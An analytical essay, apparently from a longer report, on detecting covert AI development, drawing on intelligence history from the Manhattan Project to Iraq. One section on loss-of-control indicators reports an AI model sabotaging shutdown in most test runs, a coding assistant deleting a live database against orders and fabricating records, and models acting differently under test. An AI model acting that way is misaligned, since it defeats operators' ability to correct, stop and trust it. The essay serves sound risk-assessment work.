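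If a government announces that it has found a covert AI site and the developer quietly removes the chips before inspectors arrive, the inspectors will find an empty hall, as they would after a false alarm. An analyst who raised a false alarm can therefore claim to have scared the developer off. To tell these cases apart, officials can list, before they act, what a cancelled project would leave behind, such as purchase records, cooling equipment far too large for the building's stated use, and former staff. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warning outcomes range from full success to complete failure, so warnings should not be sorted simply into successes and failures. A warning that identified a real project but put it in the wrong province would fall in between.

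### Denial and deception

*Denial* hides true evidence from an observer, while *deception* gives her false evidence or a false explanation of true evidence. A developer practises denial by roofing over his cooling units, and deception by putting up a sign that falsely identifies the site as a "Weather Forecasting Centre".

The sign is an example of what Grabo calls *cover*, an innocent explanation for activity that is too big to hide. Armies have traditionally claimed to be on manoeuvres. The Soviet Union did so in the summer of 1968 while it prepared to invade Czechoslovakia, and the excuse partly worked even though Western intelligence had long expected it. Cover suits AI developers especially well, because they only need to lie about what the chips are doing.

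*Strategic Military Deception* (1982), edited by Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, distinguishes two types of deception. *Ambiguity-increasing* deception presents several plausible possibilities so that the target spreads its forces too thinly or waits too long. *Misleading* deception makes one false possibility look true. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used both types by threatening coasts from Norway to the Balkans and building a detailed false case for a landing near Calais.

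A state with a covert AI project could increase ambiguity by starting construction at ten sites and putting chips in only one. This would work even on observers who suspected a trick, because they would still have to watch all ten. To mislead observers, the state could open a grand national AI centre and do the serious work elsewhere.

Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), a study of surprise and deception in war, describes the ideal result of deception as an enemy who is "quite certain, very decisive and wrong". Whaley found that deceivers almost always succeed, even against skilled deceivers, and that the same few tricks work repeatedly. Where attackers achieved surprise, the victim was wrong about the place in 72 per cent of cases, the time in 66 per cent and the strength of the attack in 57 per cent. The true success rate of deception may be lower than he found, because deceptions that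 fooled nobody are less likely to enter the historical record.

Deceivers often mislead their own side as well. The Japanese navy's war plan of 5 November 1941 gave accurate details of the coming attacks on the Philippines and South-East Asia but left out Pearl Harbor, which officers discussed only in person. A spy who stole the plan would have been badly misled about the war, even though the document was genuine. During the Korean War, American officers directed a naval bombardment in support of a landing that only the most senior commanders knew was a bluff. An engineer at a covert AI site might sincerely believe that the machines forecast the weather, so her honesty alone would not make her account reliable.

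People are easiest to deceive when the deception supports what they already believe. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), explains that people fit new information into their expectations. This is often sensible, since a report that contradicts everything else is usually mistaken. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who studied the psychology of analysis, applied this to deception in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981). A deceiver who supports the target's existing belief needs little false evidence, because the target will explain away whatever doesn't fit. Changing the belief takes much more, and each extra piece is another chance to make a mistake. The Germans already thought the Allies would most likely land at Calais, so the Allies mostly had to encourage that belief.

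Deception can cause false alarms as well as missed detections. Observers who think a country is years behind in AI will readily believe that its laboratories are struggling. A weak government that wants to look strong may plant hints of a secret project, which observers will readily believe if they already think the country is racing ahead.

### Checking for deception

Heuer and Randolph Pherson collected the usual checks in *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010). Suppose an observer receives a leaked file that says a ministry bought its AI chips for weather forecasting. She would ask:

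- **Motive.** Would the ministry gain if she believed the file?
- **Opportunity.** Could the ministry get false information to her?
- **Means.** Could it produce a convincing forgery?
- **Past practice.** Has it done this kind of thing before?
- **Control of sources.** Could it have written the file itself, or put pressure on the leaker?

She would also compare the file with evidence from elsewhere, such as the supplier's delivery records.

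Most governments will have the motive, opportunity and means to deceive whether or not this file is genuine, so checking for those establishes only that deception is possible. Checking who controls each source is more useful because the answer differs from one report to the next. Grabo advises gathering the reports that are known to be true, or that come from reliable sources with no reason to deceive, and judging everything else against them.

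She also tells analysts to watch the hardware, since an attacker can say anything but must eventually move his forces. This advice is less useful for AI, because the same chips can serve a lawful business or a covert project.

These checks are all limited because someone who suspects deception can explain away any evidence. They can assume that the ministry planted a file showing the chips are for weather forecasting, or that it is hiding the file if none turns up. Suspicion can also lead people to miss a real threat, as when Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of a German invasion in 1941 as attempts to provoke him into war. Grabo thinks it foolish not to expect deception once an opponent is clearly mobilising, but analysts looking for a covert AI project don't yet know whether anyone is mobilising.

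The likelihood ratio limits how much suspicion the weather-forecasting file can justify, since the file is evidence for a covert project only if guilty ministries produce such files more often than innocent ones do. The observer can also work out what else the ministry would have had to fake. Forging one file is easy, but it is much harder to also forge the supplier's accounts and the customs records and make the delivery drivers' memories match.

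### Warning signs in AI systems themselves

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the indicator method to a different danger, an AI system that its operators can no longer restrain or correct. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave as intended.
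- **Manipulation:** singling out and exploiting vulnerable users or poorly supervised settings.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what the operators allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but causes failure or harm in new situations.
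- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated deployments.

These are seven behaviours to watch for. The authors count only documented cases, from laboratories or ordinary use, as *indications*, and they found some for each behaviour. In one set of experiments, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records.

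The report also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, indications appear only in research; at level 2, there are isolated incidents in real use; at level 4, incidents are widespread; and at level 5, control has broken down. The authors do not say which level applies today, and their definitions support more than one answer. They describe the database incident as isolated, which suggests level 2. Yet they also find three indicators in it, along with concealment and real damage, all of which appear in the description of level 4.

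Some of the indications would also fail Grabo's test of rarity. The authors treat insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12 per cent of AI-generated files. A system that was simply bad at security would write the same code.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their framework. Control may fail in ways nobody has foreseen, dangerous systems may be in wide use by level 4, and AI may act faster than people can respond.

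Watching a concealed human project is harder than testing an AI model in other ways. Researchers can run the same shutdown test on a model a hundred times, then change one instruction and run it again, but observers of a ministry see events happen only once. A model may behave better when it detects a test, but its developer can still examine its records, whereas the people running a covert project control most of the records an observer would want. They can also read a published list of indicators and avoid producing them, so an absence of incidents (level 0 for AI systems) would be much less reassuring about a ministry.

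### More noise, and the value of human sources

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) suggests that AI could also help analysts follow more indicators across more data. It describes two main obstacles to predicting events: crises are too rare to provide much training data, and individual leaders' intentions are hard to model. Training data is even scarcer for covert AI projects.

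In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, expects AI to make spies more valuable. The article appeared in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* but gives his own view. He argues that as AI makes technical collection cheap, more countries will have it and each will gain less of an advantage from it. AI will also produce convincing disinformation in bulk. He imagines a country that fakes ten phone calls for every real call worth intercepting. An eavesdropper could not tell which calls were real, but a human agent might know that a particular call had taken place, even without knowing what was said.

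AI will also help dishonest informants, as Mulligan acknowledges. Anyone with a plausible job title could use a language model to invent a history, a steady supply of secrets and the photographs to support them. AI-controlled cameras and drones will also make it more dangerous for honest agents to meet their handlers. His argument therefore supports valuing sources who have proved reliable over time, but not trusting a stranger who claims to know about a secret data centre.

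The noise will also affect some kinds of technical evidence more than others. A developer can fake a thousand documents or phone calls with almost no effort, but it has to change something on the ground to deceive a rival government watching by satellite. The satellite can show that a building gives off 100 megawatts of heat, but the rival may need a source inside the building to learn what the machines are computing, and even that source may know only the cover story.

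## Secret weapons programmes and what revealed them

Most of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched the dials of machines that separated uranium, and their supervisors told them only which readings to aim for. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost about $2 billion. Germany never found out how far the project had got. The Soviet Union, then an American ally, had known about it for years by the time the American public learned of it, when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

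### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project left many signs that outsiders could notice. Oak Ridge grew to 75,000 residents but appeared on no public map. Copper was scarce, so the project borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind its magnets. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful war contracts, asked about a huge plant at Hanford in Washington State, and the secretary of war persuaded him to stop asking. In a letter that July, Truman told a friend that the land was for a plant to make an explosive secret weapon, though he apparently didn't know what kind. *Understanding New Nuclear Threats* (Zegart, 2022) therefore overstates his ignorance when it says he had no idea the project existed until he became president.

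In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper reported that Robert Oppenheimer was running a secret town in New Mexico. The reporter had the location and director right, but could only repeat local rumours about the town's purpose, including one about a beam that would stop aircraft engines.

Carelessness was common too. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites the project's official history, which counts over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been loose talk. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the "devastating energy" in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. A German agent who inferred an American bomb project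 from the sermons would have reached a correct conclusion from evidence unrelated to the project.

German physicists were unlikely to suspect an American atomic bomb programme. They had failed to get a reactor working and had assumed that the Americans were behind them. When their British captors told them about Hiroshima, several at first refused to believe it.

### What Flyorov could learn from missing papers

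Georgy Flyorov, the Soviet physicist who wrote to Stalin in 1942, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and he wanted to keep up with the subject. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he searched the journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. Without any leaked information, he concluded that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb.

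American physicists voluntarily withheld some papers during the war. In a letter of March 1946, the editor of *Physical Review* forwarded a batch of them for publication (APS News, 2024).

Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so chance could hardly explain a complete stop. But the Americans began withholding papers in 1940 as a precaution in case a bomb turned out to be possible. At that point their government was paying for only small studies and had not decided to build anything. Many physicists had also left fission research to work on radar. Flyorov could therefore infer that Western scientists took the idea of a bomb seriously, but he could not tell whether anyone had built a factory, which method they had chosen, or when they might finish.

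Flyorov's inference left a lot of room for error. He drew the same conclusion about both sides from the same silence, and although he was right about one, he greatly overestimated the German effort. German physicists were studying fission, but in 1942 the German authorities decided against a large effort to build a bomb.

Soviet spies had already supplied better evidence. By the autumn of 1941, about six months before Flyorov's letter, agents in London had reported that a British committee considered a uranium bomb feasible. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked first on the British project and then at Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The security chief, Lavrenty Beria, worried that the spies' material might be disinformation, but Soviet physicists could settle that by repeating the measurements. The first Soviet bomb, tested in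 August 1949, was a close copy of the plutonium bomb Fuchs had described.

How much Flyorov's letter contributed is uncertain. According to a biographical note in Scientific Russia, he came back from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Soviet scientists also did not need a gap in publication to become interested in a bomb. In February 1941 V. A. Maslov urged military work on atomic energy in a secret letter to the defence commissar, citing research papers that had mostly appeared abroad.

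### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its work on them. From the mid-1970s it built a research organisation called Biopreparat, which claimed to serve civilian purposes as a cover story, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, in the Irish Times, puts its staff at several thousand scientists and technicians. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later put the figure at over 30,000.

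The first strong indication of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from an accident. In April 1979, maintenance staff at Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood downwind, killing at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the discovery through declassified documents. The first report appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then re-examined their satellite images and intercepts from the spring and found evidence they had not recognised as important: roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

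The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, which was a good cover story because anthrax was endemic in the area and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. American analysts rejected it, but they still supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle, because they thought inhaled anthrax killed within days and people had gone on dying for nearly two months.

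The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the case. He pointed out that there was no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which contaminated meat should have caused, and he began to doubt the sources. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk told Meselson he had noticed nothing unusual. By 1988 Meselson was calling the Soviet explanation "completely plausible".

Meselson changed his mind after Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted the truth in 1992 and let him visit. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, and nearly all of those whose whereabouts his team could establish had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. Forgotten studies from the 1950s showed that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause symptoms, whereas both sides had assumed it acted faster. The agencies had been right about the leak but wrong about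 the meat. Meselson's objection to the meat was sound, but he had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The Sverdlovsk accident exposed one site but not the network of civilian institutes. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, revealed the network after defecting to Britain in October 1989. His name was not public until The Spectator (1993) printed it. Wampler and Blanton judge that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the programme. The accident had also prompted Moscow to open a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American officials did not learn the plant's full extent until they visited in 1995.

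### Iraq's calutrons

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium that eventually employed thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. It tried several methods but relied mainly on *calutrons*, the electromagnetic machines that the operators at Oak Ridge had tended. The United States had abandoned them soon after the Second World War because they were inefficient, and had published much of their design.

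Western analysts were paying more attention to centrifuges, the modern method, because Iraq was buying parts for them abroad. Calutrons need large magnets and a lot of electricity, but Iraq could make most of the equipment itself. Zegart notes that Iraq hid some facilities in a date palm grove and buried the power lines that would have revealed them from above. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s. They checked the material Iraq had declared and did not search the other buildings.

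Intelligence agencies believed that Iraq still wanted a nuclear bomb, but they underestimated how much it had already built. In March 1990 customs officers at Heathrow caught a shipment of electrical parts suitable for nuclear detonators on its way to Baghdad. Yet in the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft bombed a calutron plant at Tarmiya without knowing what it was for. After the war, satellite images showed Iraqis moving large metal discs that puzzled analysts until a veteran of Oak Ridge recognised them. An Iraqi defector described the programme that spring. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots, and in July Iraq admitted to the programme.

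Iraq concealed its programme for nearly ten years, until it lost a war and had to accept inspections. The Heritage Foundation, in *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*, later used the case to argue that American agencies are poor at detecting illicit weapons programmes. Heritage was campaigning for missile defences, but its criticism was fair in the case of Iraq. Iraq had chosen a uranium enrichment method from the 1940s, while analysts were looking for signs of the methods a well-equipped country would use in the 1980s.

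### The reactor at al-Kibar

Syria hid something much smaller, a single reactor in a desert valley near the Euphrates, built with North Korean help from about 2001. Analysts noticed the building in American satellite photographs but could not tell what it was. Extra walls and a false roof disguised its shape, and the cooling pipes to the river ran underground. The site also lacked the air defences an observer would expect around a secret reactor, which made it less conspicuous but left it unprotected.

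Early in 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside a building in Syria, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer. They showed parts of a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building that September, and Syria cleared the rubble and put up another one on the site. IAEA inspectors who visited in 2008 still found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

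American officials were confident that the Syrian building was a reactor but much less confident that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. Cullen Nutt, whose research Zegart summarises, attributes their caution to the agencies' overestimate of Iraq's weapons in 2003, and argues that analysts demand more proof after an overestimate. Israeli intelligence had underestimated Libya's nuclear programme, so it reached conclusions faster and on less evidence. This worked in Syria because the building was a reactor. If it had not been, the same approach would have produced a false alarm, and perhaps an air strike.

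The Jewish Policy Center, an American advocacy group, says that Israel's evidence "blindsided" the Bush administration. The administration then declined to attack, so better detection might not have changed its response. *Improving Role of Intel*, an article in the CIA's own journal, makes a similar point. It says policymakers decided that they had no strong means of stopping the nuclear weapons programmes of North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan once those programmes were fully under way.

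### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a religious movement with about 10,000 followers in Japan, showed that a private group could hide a chemical weapons programme. It recruited science graduates, bought chemicals through its own companies, and built a plant to make the nerve gas sarin at its compound near Mount Fuji.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons first, without success. In the summer of 1993, members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody fell ill because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. Neighbours complained about the smell and officials collected some of the fluid, but nobody tested it for anthrax until years later. The attack came to light only because members confessed after the police had arrested them for other crimes.

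In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police suspected a resident who kept chemicals at home and whose wife was among the victims. The next month people living near the cult's compound complained of foul fumes. By November police scientists had found a breakdown product of sarin in soil from the area, and a newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. The cult stopped production and disguised the plant as a shrine. It then heard that the police were planning raids and released sarin on the Tokyo subway two days before they took place, killing more than a dozen people.

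The police had good physical evidence for four months before the attack. They were slow to act on it partly because Japanese officials were wary of interfering with a registered religion such as Aum. The cult had kept its sarin work secret for less than two years. Discovery also hastened the attack, because the cult expected a raid and rushed to use what it still had.

### How often American intelligence was right

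Individual cases cannot show how often an intelligence service gets such judgements right. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount tried to find out in *Misestimation* (2014), which compares declassified American estimates with what historians now know about 17 nuclear weapons programmes. Zegart calls it the best assessment available and lists their results:

| American estimates | Programmes |
|---|---|
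| Correct (3) | China, Pakistan, Brazil |
| Too low (5) | Soviet Union, Israel, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq before 1991 |
| Too high (9) | Germany, France, India, South Africa, Argentina, Libya, North Korea, Iran, Iraq before 2003 |

Montgomery and Mount tested twelve possible causes of error and found the most consistent support for two: American policy towards a country created blind spots in collecting and analysing evidence, and analysts misjudged how much the country wanted a bomb.

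Warnings that shift with policy can still be correct. In a 2010 interview for Koch's *Weapons grade*, Montgomery noted that American warnings about North Korea enriching uranium had grown louder as relations worsened in the early 2000s, and he thought the claim dubious. In November of that year, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall containing what it said were 2,000 centrifuges.

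Zegart objects that the study sets too strict a standard. The study counts one estimate as too high for saying that a French test would be possible by November 1959, three months before the test took place. Much also depends on the date of the estimate, as the German case shows. Jackson's introduction to a *Book Review Roundtable* on Vince Houghton's *The Nuclear Spies* presents American intelligence on the German bomb as a great success. In 1942 the Americans had feared that Germany was ahead, but by the end of 1944 they had captured papers showing that it was far behind. Houghton credits them with finding this out, while Montgomery and Mount count the German programme as one that was overestimated.

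Two other studies found the agencies much more accurate. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War and found that the Americans and British were right well over 90 per cent of the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, the reverse of what Montgomery and Mount found.

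Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined close to 200 testable American assessments of whether countries wanted nuclear weapons, made between 1957 and 1966, and found nearly 80 per cent correct. The figures in his online appendix imply that accuracy rose from about 49 per cent in 1957 and 1958 to about 87 per cent from 1960 onwards. In those first two years, most mistakes were false alarms about countries such as Japan and Canada, and things that analysts had treated as certain happened only 43 per cent of the time. Miller credits the improvement to learning from early failures.

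These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different things. Montgomery and Mount give each programme one verdict, while Miller counts every testable assessment. He finds that the agencies were right in 9 of 11 assessments of Israel, even though they discovered its programme so late that an official post-mortem followed. Miller also includes countries that never sought a bomb, which are easier to get right, whereas Montgomery and Mount include only countries that did. An earlier version of their paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the 25 states then thought to have tried. Because their sample leaves out countries with no programme, it cannot show how often the agencies would raise a false alarm about one.

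For detecting a covert AI project, Bollfrass's findings about what makes estimates worse may be more useful than any overall score. Agencies did worse with large, complex programmes, even though these gave them more to see. They also did worse with programmes that imported much of their equipment, which surprised him because shipments should be easy to track. He found that regular inspections of civilian plants improved estimates even when inspectors only checked the accounts, though they did not help enough at Tuwaitha.

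The most serious underestimate concerned the Soviet Union. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recalls that American agencies thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in 1953, and that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected it to take them 20 years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. The Americans had missed the preparations, but they learned of the test within days because one of their aircraft collected radioactive dust.

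### People, pictures, purchases and accidents

Insiders supplied what other evidence lacked, usually the purpose of a site. Fuchs, Pasechnik and the Iraqi defector all explained work that outsiders had seen only in part, and photographs from al-Kibar provided similar information without a witness. But such access depends on luck and can come late. Biopreparat had been running for about fifteen years when Pasechnik defected.

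Informants can also be wrong, and checking their claims against satellite images is not always enough. In 2001 the *Sunday Times* reported that Iraq had tested a nuclear bomb in 1989. Its source was a nervous man who came to a reporter's hotel room and said he was an Iraqi nuclear scientist. A British professor, who knew what he was supposed to find, then studied satellite images of the place the man had described and saw a tunnel, a railway and a sensitive military zone. Zegart recounts that Frank Pabian, a former weapons inspector, saw farmland, a road and two ordinary ammunition stores in the same images.

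Satellite imagery works best when analysts know what their target should look like. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, credits satellites with revealing that China's nuclear programme was more ambitious than the Americans had believed. Satellites were less useful for India, whose reactors could serve a civilian or a military programme. Miller's appendix cites the historian Jeffrey Richelson's judgement that no satellite could reveal whether India would build a bomb, because the Indian government had not decided.

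Purchases can give earlier notice, because a developer has to buy equipment before using it. In 2003 the CIA learned that a ship called the *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American and British officials had the ship stopped and confronted Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up his programme that December. Researchers have since tried to detect such trade by searching records in bulk. A pilot project described in NTI's *Signals in the Noise* applied machine learning to more than four million trade records and produced 50 new leads. The US government added at least ten entities identified by the wider project to an export-control list, but nobody knows how many illicit buyers the software overlooked. Purchases can also draw attention to the wrong thing, as the centrifuge parts did in Iraq.

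Accidents are hard to fake or prevent. The developer does not choose their timing, and they may leave evidence with people who have no reason to keep quiet, such as the families in Sverdlovsk or the cult's neighbours. But an accident reveals only that something went wrong in a particular place, and the developer usually gets to explain it first, as in Sverdlovsk, where Yeltsin's admission came thirteen years after the deaths.

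### What the record leaves out

Every programme described here eventually came to light, so we cannot use these cases to estimate what share of covert programmes are ever discovered. The delays before discovery are also biased towards shorter ones, because a programme that stays hidden for 50 years is less likely to be in the record yet than one that stayed hidden for five. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and announced this in 1993. Foreign agencies had long suspected a programme, but they might still be arguing about whether it had produced finished weapons if the government had said nothing. Aum's anthrax attack would probably have stayed unknown if the cult had broken up peacefully in 1994.

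AI projects also leave different traces. They handle no material as distinctive as enriched uranium or anthrax, and they need no test that foreign aircraft can detect. Uranium particles survived the demolition of al-Kibar, and tissue samples from Sverdlovsk still showed, 13 years later, how people had died. If an AI developer wipes its storage and moves its chips to a lawful data centre, inspectors may find nothing in either building that shows what the chips had computed.

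## False alarms about secret programmes

American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. In October 2002 they told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding it and also had chemical and biological weapons. The teams that searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no revived nuclear programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Official investigators later reconstructed the mistake almost report by report. Many of the same errors appear in false alarms that involved fewer people and less evidence.

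### Team B and the missing submarine detector

In 1976 a presidential advisory board persuaded the CIA to let outsiders re-examine the evidence behind its estimates of Soviet strategy. The outsiders, known as Team B, considered whether the Soviet Union could find American missile submarines. Navies usually find submarines by sound, but Soviet researchers had also worked for years on non-acoustic methods, such as detecting the disturbed water a submarine leaves behind. American intelligence had no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed such a system. Team B thought this odd after so much research, and suggested the navy might already have one.

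Team B's mistake was its last step, where it became more suspicious because the Americans had seen nothing. They were at least as likely to see nothing if the Soviets had no working system as if they had a hidden one.

The suspicion may have been partly right. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) describes a declassified CIA report on Soviet equipment for tracking submarines without sonar, and mentions a Soviet submarine that followed an American missile submarine for six days. But following one submarine is much easier than locating a whole fleet at once, which a first strike would require. Team B's argument would have implied a secret system in any field where expensive Soviet research had failed.

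The panel's members wrote in their report, which the CIA has since released, that officials had deliberately chosen people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The Senate Intelligence Committee later accepted some of the panel's technical criticisms but complained that its members represented only one segment of opinion. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with exposing mirror-imaging at the CIA, the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. That criticism was fair, but a panel of pessimists was unlikely to notice where the CIA had overestimated the threat.

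Team B's conclusions soon leaked, and opponents of arms control used them to argue for more weapons. Nobody can separate the panel's effect on military spending from everything else that drove it up.

### Operation RYaN

On 25 March 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers in a secret talk that they must now work to prevent a Western nuclear first strike. According to the National Security Archive (2018), he had no evidence that NATO intended one. He announced an operation called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", which required officers abroad to watch for a list of indicators and report them to Moscow.

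Some of the indicators were almost useless. The Nuclear Museum describes how officers in London watched for changes in the number of lit windows at night and in the price donor centres paid for blood. Officials work late for many reasons, and British blood donors are unpaid, so there was no price to track.

The officers' incentives did more damage than the list. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called the operation a vicious circle. Jones explains in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, and their reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more. If an officer sends alarming reports whatever he believes, they have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they provide no evidence however many he sends.

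The operation also became hard to stop. According to Unredacted (2014), files from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, show that the KGB created 300 posts to transmit and evaluate RYaN reports. In July 1984 a later KGB chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, set up a new division to run the operation. A quiet year could not refute the theory, because an attacker planning a surprise would also try to keep things quiet.

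Some Western observers thought the Soviet alarm was propaganda. A CIA historical study (1997) concludes that the fear was probably genuine, and that Moscow was also reacting to American-led naval operations. Those operations would have looked threatening whether the United States meant to attack or only to intimidate. The result was a war scare in 1983, and that November some Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war, but any extra risk came from preparing for an attack that nobody had planned.

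### Tunnels in North Korea and China

In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that spy satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a mountain at Kumchang-ri, 25 miles from the country's main nuclear centre at Yongbyon. Unnamed officials said intelligence analysts expected a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* attributes the suspicion to the heaps of excavated soil, which implied a space large enough for a reactor, and to nearby dams and a pipeline that could have cooled it. The Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction* criticises the press for continuing to repeat the story after the Pentagon denied it.

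North Korea said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million to let Americans look. It eventually accepted food aid instead, and a team of 14 inspected the site in May 1999. They found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex.

Finding the tunnels empty proved little. *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) reports the State Department spokesman's statement that construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would expect to see nuclear equipment. The tunnels' shape was better evidence, because the US government's report judged them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, especially one like North Korea's at Yongbyon, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A second team found the site unchanged a year later.

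After the inspection, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food worth about $300 million, though the American government insisted that the aid was purely humanitarian. That was a high price for inspecting empty tunnels, but far cheaper than bombing them. The inspection did not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in North Korea, which later turned out to have a centrifuge hall.

A larger set of tunnels caused another false alarm in 2011. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist, had spent three years with his students at Georgetown University studying the "Underground Great Wall", the network in which China protects its nuclear missiles. They used satellite images, blogs, military journals and a television drama. The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets* (2011) calls the result the largest body of public knowledge about the tunnels. But the study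 suggested that the tunnels might hide 3,000 warheads, about ten times the usual estimate.

Karber asked why China would need about 3,000 miles of tunnels for only about 300 warheads. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) answered that a country with a small arsenal might well dig that much to protect it from a first strike. A country with thousands of warheads might dig too, so the length of the tunnels is weak evidence of what is in them.

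China's supply of plutonium was much better evidence, because a country cannot build warheads without nuclear material. In *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis cites a leaked American estimate that China had made 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes for weapons. Assuming 4 to 8 kilograms per warhead, he calculates that China had probably ever made no more than 375 plutonium warheads, and at most 700.

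Lewis and his colleague Gregory Kulacki also traced Karber's figures on Chinese warheads to their source. Karber had cited several Chinese blog posts about an essay attributed to a student in Singapore, which copied an anonymous message from a 1995 internet forum. That message relied on another user's summary of an article in a Hong Kong magazine. The magazine had apparently taken its numbers, with small changes, from a 1986 article by an American, Bradley Hahn. Karber's several Chinese sources thus apparently repeated a single old American estimate. One of the bloggers had even noticed the resemblance to Hahn's article.

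According to Politico's *Meet the Nuclear Sleuths Shaking Up U.S. Spycraft*, the claim reached senior Pentagon officials and led to a congressional hearing. The direct harm seems to have been mostly wasted attention, partly because outside experts could check the sources and publish their objections within weeks.

### How the miss of 1991 shaped the error of 2002

In a joint National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and with high confidence that it had biological and chemical weapons, including perhaps 500 tonnes of chemical agents. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical and biological stocks at about the same time.

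President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Case Study* starts with the surprises of the 1990s. In November 1990 analysts had seen no coordinated nuclear programme and judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s, but the programme was far more advanced than they believed. They also thought that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but Iraq admitted in 1995 to having made 30,165 litres.

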